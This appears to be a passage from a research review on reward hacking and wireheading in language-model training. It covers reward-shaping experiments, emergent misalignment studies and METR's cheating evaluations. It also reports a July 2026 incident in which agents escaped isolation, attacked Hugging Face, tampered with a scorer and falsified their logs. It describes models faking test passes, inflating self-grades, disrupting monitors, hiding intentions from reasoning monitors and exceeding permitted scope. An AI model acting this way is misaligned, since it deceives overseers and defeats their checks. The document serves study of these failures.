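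At the start of training the two scores are about equal, so the reward is about 0.5, where the curve is steepest. Raising the score from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 points above adds only 0.01. This flattening is useful because the highest scores are the least informative. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the reward model's implied probability tracked the judged quality of the answers up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, and tracked it less closely above that.

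They also prove that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1 / (1 − γ)², but at their discount rate of 0.999 this limit is a million. A simpler explanation for the practical benefit is that an answer receives the sigmoid reward only once, at its end, and a number between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

The table compares methods after one pass through the training data. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the language model DeepSeek-V3, used as a judge, rated the trained model's answer above the starting model's, with an adjustment for length. MT-Bench is a test of conversation scored from 0 to 10.

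| Method | Win rate | Answer length relative to the starting model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Plain training | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Averaged reward models | 60.7 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Standardising | 0.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Clipping | 0.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
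| Separate scores for length and quality | 0.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Regularised reward model | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

### Why the form of the bound matters

Clipping failed completely in this experiment. It kept each reward within one standard deviation of a running average, so the limit rose with the average as the language model learned to score higher. Standardising rewards by a running average and standard deviation has the same weakness, because an answer that scores one standard deviation above the current average always earns 1, however inflated that average has become.

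The next table shows what a language model gains by scoring one point above its current average, using invented scores with a standard deviation of 1. Early in training, the average is 0 and all scores so far have been between −2 and 2. Later, the average is 6 and the highest score so far is 8. The reference answer always scores 0.

| Method | Gain early in training | Gain later in training |
|---|---|---|
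| Clipping around a running average | 1 | 1 |
| Standardising | 1 | 1 |
| Min-max scaling | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Fixed ceiling of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.23 | 0.002 |

Clipping and standardising never weaken the incentive to push the score higher. The sigmoid almost removes that incentive but leaves the KL penalty as strong as before, so the penalty should hold the model roughly where it is. Fu and colleagues also tried fixed ceilings, and lower ones reduced the damage.

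Min-max scaling is a partial exception, because it also tracks running values. It subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the range. As the range widens, each extra point of score adds less to the scaled reward, which may explain why the method worked for one pass through the data. During a second pass, the win rates of min-max scaling and the averaged reward models declined, while the sigmoid's stayed high.

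An upper limit on the reward is not enough by itself. The logarithm of a sigmoid can't rise above 0, but it has no lower limit, so a bad answer can still receive a very large penalty. This may be why it did worse than the plain sigmoid, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The position of the curve also matters. Fu and colleagues tried a sigmoid that is steepest when the answer scores 3 points above the reference. The model learned slowly at first, where the curve is nearly flat, and hacked the reward later, because the curve is steepest where the scores are least reliable.

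The sigmoid doesn't change which answers the reward model prefers, and Fu and colleagues accept that it hardly improves the best model found during training. Its main benefit is keeping the model being trained near its best for longer.

### Where the sigmoid made less difference

Fu and colleagues then compared the sigmoid with plain training on a second data set, using four language models. Under PPO, plain training collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero. Both models stayed stable with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse under either method.

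The effect was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic and already rescales rewards within each group of answers. Plain and sigmoid training were both stable on Gemma2-2B, and plain training did slightly better on Qwen3-4B-Base, with a win rate of about 84 per cent against 81 with the sigmoid. This supports the idea that much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from protecting the critic. But on Llama3.1-8B, GRPO's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent under plain training while the observed reward kept rising. With the sigmoid, the win rate still fell, to about 62 per cent. Since GRPO has no critic, this looks like ordinary over-optimisation, which the sigmoid reduced but didn't prevent.

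DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model, reached about 74 per cent on the same model. For conversational data of this kind, designers may do better without one.

DeepSeek-V3 was the only judge in the main comparison. Fu and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-5-nano, for the second data set, and two of them checked 200 of its decisions by hand. They agreed with it about 75 per cent of the time and with each other 78 per cent. This check covered only models trained with the sigmoid on the second data set, so it doesn't confirm the ranking in the table. A quirk of the judge could hardly explain the gap between win rates of 70 per cent and 0, but it could easily explain the four-point gap between the sigmoid and min-max scaling.

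### Ensembles, KL penalties and early stopping

Several reward models should be harder for a language model to exploit than one, because an error in one may not appear in the others. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, averaging the weights of five reward models raised the win rate from 0.1 to 60.7 per cent. The five differed in random seeds and learning rates but were trained on the same data, so they probably shared some mistakes.

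Shared mistakes limit what averaging can do. If each of k models has errors with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of c, the average of their scores has an error variance of

c + (1 − c)/k

Averaging five reward models reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.2 if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. Averaging weights is not quite the same as averaging scores, but neither removes errors that the models share. Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble on a language model task, where it improved true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

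KL penalties mainly had the same effect as stopping training earlier. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalised model earned more observed reward at a given KL divergence, but no more gold reward. It ended at a point the unpenalised model had already passed through. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1, the observed reward fell and the win rate improved, as one would also expect from stopping earlier.

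If a penalty does no more than early stopping, designers could instead stop training at the right moment, but that moment is hard to recognise. In the best-of-n example, the observed reward is still climbing steadily when the gold score peaks, so designers can't detect the peak from the observed reward's curve. They can have people judge samples from several stages of training, but this is slow and costly.

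With the sigmoid, it matters less exactly when training stops. Fu and colleagues found that the win rate was high around the point where the sigmoid reward levelled off, and they suggest using this plateau as a signal to stop. A sigmoid reward can't exceed 1, so it must eventually level off whether or not the answers are good. The signal worked in these experiments because the plateau came before the reward model's errors began to lower the win rate. With a less accurate reward model, the win rate could fall well before the plateau.

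### Training against the worst case

Liu and colleagues' method, described in the section on random choice, trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation between observed and true reward. In the language model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the observed reward, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The researchers assumed a correlation of 0.4, which sets the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference policy at about 2.3. Their agent did better than the ensemble in the worst case.

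Designers have no principled way to choose the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for a traffic simulation to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. But the worst case depends on the assumed correlation, which they acknowledge makes the results harder to interpret.

One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections and the cost of restrictions in a simulated pandemic. Designers can then use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy is most likely to sacrifice. This version performed worse when the researchers evaluated it on features that were not used in training, while the general version did almost as well as before.

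The experiments also revealed a practical weakness in methods that penalise departures from a reference policy. These methods use a neural network to estimate how far the agent has departed, and in an earlier method that network was trained too little. The agent could therefore receive less than the full penalty for entering situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the network for longer made the earlier method more robust without changing its objective.

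### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

When designers find that a reward model overrates long answers, they can subtract a length penalty from its score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can push the language model towards a different fault.

For example, suppose a language model starts out giving plain answers 80 per cent of the time, padded ones 10 per cent and overconfident ones 10 per cent. The reward model wrongly adds 2 points for padding and 1 for overconfidence, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.5. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these proportions:

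| Training | Plain | Padded | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| On the original reward | 11% | 78% | 11% |
| After removing the bonus for padding | 49% | 6% | 45% |

The correction nearly eliminates padding but makes overconfident answers four times as common. If overconfident answers do more harm than padded ones, the correction could make the model worse overall. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers wouldn't reveal this, because the test would show only that padding no longer increased the reward and that the bonus for overconfidence was unchanged.

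Lamparth and colleagues observed something similar in a real language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every hundred tokens, using four random seeds per setting. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed during training, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

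It is less clear that the pressure moved from length to confidence in the way the example describes. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" take up tokens, so a penalty on length discourages them directly. Designers face the same practical problem either way, because a correction aimed at one trait changed another they weren't measuring.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction of a reward bias from one that shifts the problem elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the evaluators know the true reward of every answer in the set, because the trained model may favour answers that are rare in the set. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias was gone. They recommend optimising at least two language models against the corrected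 reward, then measuring accuracy and changes in length, confidence and flattery.

Fu and colleagues' table may contain an example of over-optimisation. One method trained separate scores for length and quality and used only the quality score as the reward, yet its answers grew to four times their original length, the longest of any method.

### Learning means as if they were ends

A reward model can also be wrong when people's judgements are sensible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables.

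Common methods of reward learning assume that people prefer whichever piece of behaviour has the higher total reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen next, so they may prefer behaviour that ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge in this way and compare single steps, these methods learn the value of each state instead of its reward even with unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons doesn't correct the error.

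A three-state example shows how much harm this can do. In the first state, the agent waits and receives a reward of 0. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small chance of reaching the second state, a preparation stage that gives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move to the third state, the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the first state.

Suppose the chance of moving on is 1 per cent and the goal gives a reward of 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 for preparing, because preparing leads to the goal. Under the learned reward, preparing forever earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03. The agent therefore never leaves the preparation state, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

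Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of reward with value leads to this outcome if the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to reach again. The proof covers only the three-state example, and they have not tested the result in experiments. They expect similar failures wherever an agent can't return to the most rewarding states often but can linger in unrewarding states that lead to them. An agent that carries out long tasks seems more likely to fail this way than a chatbot whose complete answers people compare.

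In the three-state example, the harm comes from adding up values as if they were rewards. If the waiting state has a value of 0, the preparation state is worth about 97 and the goal about 99. An agent that picks the action with the best expected next state correctly moves from preparation to the goal. Uesato and colleagues' agents used approval this way, with γ = 0. The same human judgements can therefore be safe or harmful depending on whether the algorithm treats them as values or as rewards.

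## What has been observed in language models

If a language model's reward is the grade it gives its own answers, it can get more reward by raising its grades instead of improving its answers. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested whether training produces this behaviour. Their experiment is the closest so far to a controlled test of wireheading in language models.

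Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A program scored the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 1. In the first condition, this score was the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the accuracy score. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

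In the third condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When it trained on the accuracy score instead, its accuracy reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. When the grade was the reward, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. They suggest that models inflate more on ambiguous tasks, where honest work earns less reward. But inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, so if a model judges 80 per cent of reviews correctly, its inflation can't exceed 0.20 even if it always gives itself full marks.

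Decoupling the grade from the reward, as in the second condition, cut inflation to about 0.55 for summaries and to around zero or below for the other two tasks. Part of the remaining 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because the program scored a summary by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary, so a good summary could get a low score. Decoupling removed the reward for grading too high but gave the models no reason to grade accurately.

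Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its sums right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflation as two sources of reward. But correct sums earned nothing in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do the sums and training did not discourage correct answers.

The models saw the same prompt whether or not their grades counted, so they couldn't learn from it that the grade was their reward. High grades earned high rewards, so each update made high grades more likely. This is wireheading because the models controlled how their reward was produced, but they didn't have to seek reward or break anything to get that control.

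### From small tricks to reward tampering

Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Denison and colleagues trained language-model assistants on a series of tasks. The early tasks could be gamed in simple ways, and the last ones gave the models chances to manipulate the reward itself. Models that had succeeded at gaming the early tasks were more likely to exploit the later ones, and in some cases they tampered with their reward without ever having trained on tampering.

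The earlier steps were ordinary reward hacking, and the last was wireheading. The result suggests that training can strengthen something broader than a single trick. But the researchers arranged the tasks to encourage this progression, so the study shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often it does in ordinary training.

### Anthropic's study and two attempts to follow it up

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* in November 2025. Its researchers first taught a model about certain hacks, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on invented documents about them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training on which the hacks worked.

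A model that learned to hack its reward also behaved worse on unrelated tests. Rogero (2026) reports large increases in deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from MIRI. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that three countermeasures worked. These were preventing the hacks, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model may still hack, but it is then following its instructions, so training doesn't also reinforce disobedience. Rogero cautions that nobody understands well why inoculation prompting works and that later research found gaps in it.

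In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, because outsiders couldn't inspect Anthropic's models or training tasks. They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, and coding tasks with three known ways to fake a pass. Some models read descriptions of the hacks in their prompts, along with an instruction not to use them. Others trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the hacks and got no hints.

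Models given hints nearly always learned to hack despite the instruction. Without hints, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows rates of bad behaviour for all the runs in which models learned from documents, and for three of the worst runs with hints.

| Source of knowledge | Model | Average over six tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
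| Documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Hints | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Hints | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Hints | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |

The effect was narrower than it looks from the averages. In the first run, the test about framing a colleague contributed nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. Hacking may not be the only cause. Two models behaved worse after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning, and Olmo 7B's behaviour also got slightly worse when it trained on the same tasks with the hacks disabled.

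Inoculation prompting worked less well in Golechha and colleagues' study than in Anthropic's. Olmo 7B learned to hack under all six instructions they tried, which ranged from forbidding hacks to requesting them. On two tests, it behaved worst after training with the instructions that allowed hacking. A KL penalty didn't reliably prevent hacking at any weight they tried in the main experiment, though models generally learned to hack faster with a weaker penalty.

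Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of coding tasks without the documents or the hints, leaving the models to discover hacks themselves. Both models learned to hack often, but they scored about zero on Anthropic's tests of wider misbehaviour, apart from a failure that Kimi had already shown before training. Emphatically forbidding hacks partway through training lowered the hacking rate only briefly.

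The same models do misbehave more widely after supervised training on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think the invented documents may teach a model to treat hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. If so, the spread to other behaviour depends on both what a model has learned about hacking and the rewards it earned.

The models used both ordinary reward hacking and wireheading. Some wrote the expected outputs directly into the answer, which is ordinary reward hacking because the tests ran as their programmers intended. GPT-OSS also learned to replace a program that the tests relied on with a dummy that always reported success, which is wireheading because it changed how the reward was produced. Both hacks appeared in the same training run and earned the same reward.

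### Cheating in evaluations and ordinary use

An evaluation score is not strictly a reward, because the model normally doesn't learn from it. Cheating on an evaluation shows how a model behaves after training, when it can no longer get more reward.

The evaluation organisation METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or by using strategies that the task disallows. By this definition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

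METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The result depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | about 11 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A rising score could mean more skill or more cheating, so the evaluators faced the same problem as designers who see only observed reward.

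Agents seem to cheat more on harder tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on the hardest tasks, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of attempts. The effect of greater capability is less consistent. Rogero cites one benchmark on which more capable models hacked less, and two studies that found the opposite except in one company's models.

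Instructions against reward hacking do little to prevent it. Rogero reproduces figures that METR published in June 2025, in which a model hacked in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt. The rate was still 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat" added, 70 per cent with "Please do not reward hack", and 95 per cent when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the designer likely intended. These differences may be due to chance. With 20 runs per prompt, for example, the gap between 70 and 80 per cent would be two runs.

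Some cheating involves no tampering. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. The reviewing model judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The problem also occurs outside tests. Rogero also cites a study of coding sessions with real users, in which the research group Transluce found high rates of overstated success and weakened checks, and classed nearly 2 per cent of the sessions as severe.

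### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when some of them got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and notes that the models had reduced safeguards.

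Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

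Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's developers hadn't intended. Within hours, the agents found a general way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI never implemented that check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

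The agents organised large joint projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records that the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

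Producing the answers without doing the tasks was equivalent to ordinary reward hacking. Interfering with the scorer and the records was closer to wireheading, and would have been wireheading if the agents had been learning from the score. In REALab, the standard agent carried off the blocks because doing so had raised its reward in earlier episodes. The language-model agents instead acted for days on an incorrect theory about the scorer.

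### Seeking reward or repeating what worked

A trained model may hack because it pursues reward or because training strengthened certain habits. This is the dispute introduced earlier with Turner's argument. Both explanations often predict the same behaviour.

One of the clearest cases of habit is a harmless one from OpenAI, which trained a model using a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Rogero recounts that the trained models mentioned such creatures more often, and that OpenAI then used their answers to train further models, which did the same. This is ordinary reward hacking, and it's hard to see it as a plan to obtain reward.

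Yudelson and Ivanov also favour habit as the explanation for their models' behaviour. Their models gamed the score mostly on tasks like the ones they had trained on, whereas a model with a general drive for reward should do so on any task where it is easy. On other tasks, they often tried the first trick they came up with and then gave up. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a set of hacks and a mild tendency to use them, although they acknowledge that longer training might have produced a stronger drive.

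How far reward hacking spreads to new exploits depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. After training, Qwen models used the new exploits more often only when asked to, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

The best evidence for reward-seeking comes from an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. According to Rogero, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of it to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program preferred. When the grader's preferences conflicted with human instructions, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. The model's choice depended on its beliefs about the grader's preferences, so repeating familiar tricks wouldn't explain it.

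The July agents also designed experiments to test how the scorer worked, rather than only repeating old tricks. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so even an agent that wanted a high score for itself would have had little to lose.

Habit may still have played a part. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had exploited one of its internal systems during training for more than two months before the incident, and that OpenAI resumed training after patching the faults it found. If these exploits raised the models' scores, training would have reinforced the habit of looking for more. The agents could also have been pursuing a passing score, or the appearance of success, rather than reward itself. So the incident is good evidence of planning aimed at the scorer, but it can't show whether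 reward was the final goal.

The models' written reasoning is only partly useful for detecting hacking. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" before hacking, while Kimi K2.5 hacked without announcing it. In a follow-up to their replication, Golechha, Black and Bloom compared two training runs in which the model learned to hack despite being told not to. In the run with a KL penalty, the model's reasoning didn't match what it did.

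Wang and colleagues, describing work by Baker and colleagues, note that monitoring this reasoning can catch hacks that monitoring actions alone would miss. But when developers use the monitor's verdict in training, the model can learn to hide its intentions and keep hacking, much as the agent in REALab evaded its tampering detector. The reasoning is therefore more useful as evidence if developers don't train against it.

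### A hack has to happen before training can strengthen it

The training studies fit Turner's point that reward can't strengthen an action the agent never takes. GPT-OSS failed to learn the hacks from documents alone but learned them when the prompt contained hints. Yudelson and Ivanov add that Anthropic reportedly struggled to get Claude to discover hacks without documents or hints. Yudelson and Ivanov's own models found the first hacks fairly easily, but Kimi never found any on one set of coding tasks. In another test environment, both models took the most highly rewarded action whenever they came across it, but they rarely explored enough to find it.

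A hack can take hold even if a model rarely tries it. If a model tries a hack in one of every 100,000 answers and produces 50,000 answers during training, it has about a 39 per cent chance of trying the hack at least once. If documents or hints raise the rate to one in 1,000, the model will almost certainly try the hack, and will do so about 50 times on average.

The other answers to the same problem then affect how strongly training reinforces the hack. If seven answers in a group of eight fail and the eighth passes through a hack, GRPO gives the hack an advantage of 2.65, the same as the single correct answer in the earlier example. If the other seven are correct, all eight rewards are equal and the hack gets an advantage of 0. Training therefore strengthens hacks most on problems the model can't otherwise solve.

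Practicing a series of easier hacks first, as in the 2024 study, can also make a difficult one much easier to find. If this practice raised the probability of each step in the earlier twenty-step example from 0.02 to 0.5, the chance of completing all the steps would rise from about 1 in 10³⁴ to about 1 in a million.

Capable models can also find exploits by reasoning about how a grader works. In July the agents could share what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others that had never tried the exploit. Rogero reports broad agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces hacking, but more capable models find more ways around them. Fixing a fault before the first successful hack should be safer than fixing it afterwards, because a model that has earned reward by cheating may try something similar elsewhere.

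### Whether the size of the reward mattered

None of these cases depended on a large reward. In the self-grading experiment, the reward could never exceed 1, but the models still abandoned honest grading. Africa and Ting explain this with a proof that if inflating the grade always earns 1 and honest work earns at most r < 1, inflation is better by at least 1 − r, however much the model discounts later rewards.

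Golechha and colleagues gave 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for using the right format, and didn't vary these weights. If training divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, only the ratio of the two weights can matter. It could matter, for example, if a hack would lose the format point.

The reward for honest work seems to have mattered more. In the theoretical example, tampering was worthwhile when its chance of success exceeded the honest reward divided by the reward for successful tampering. On an impossible task, honest work earns 0, so the threshold is 0, and raising the reward for a pass can't lower it. Giving half marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. But the designers would have to know which tasks were impossible, and many of the impossible tasks in July were made that way by mistake.

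These studies don't show that large rewards are safe, because no one trained the same model with small and large rewards for tampering and compared the results.

### Developers' reports and missing base rates

Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes through the developers. R&D World quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-5.6 cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR didn't change its conclusions because of this requirement, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

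OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report on the July incident. Wijk and colleagues state that the report notes every redaction important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 very long records, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything about the incident.

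The test conditions were also unusual. Researchers chose training tasks because they were easy to hack, and evaluators gave models problems near or beyond the limit of their abilities. The July agents had a hacking task, reduced safeguards and many impossible goals. Researchers can use such tests to learn what models are capable of, but a rate of 80 per cent on one very hard task can't be assumed to hold in everyday work.

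METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both used deception and went beyond its permitted scope. The cases come from public reports, private reports by companies and METR's own tests. It isn't possible to calculate how often such incidents happen without knowing how many agent runs these sources cover.

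A fall in reported cases would also be hard to interpret. METR considers it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and would worry more if a future model showed much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to reproduce such incidents and check how often similar behaviour occurred in the training data. Researchers could also retrain the model without the earlier successful hacks. If the hacking then disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence that it was a habit than the model's own account of why it cheated.
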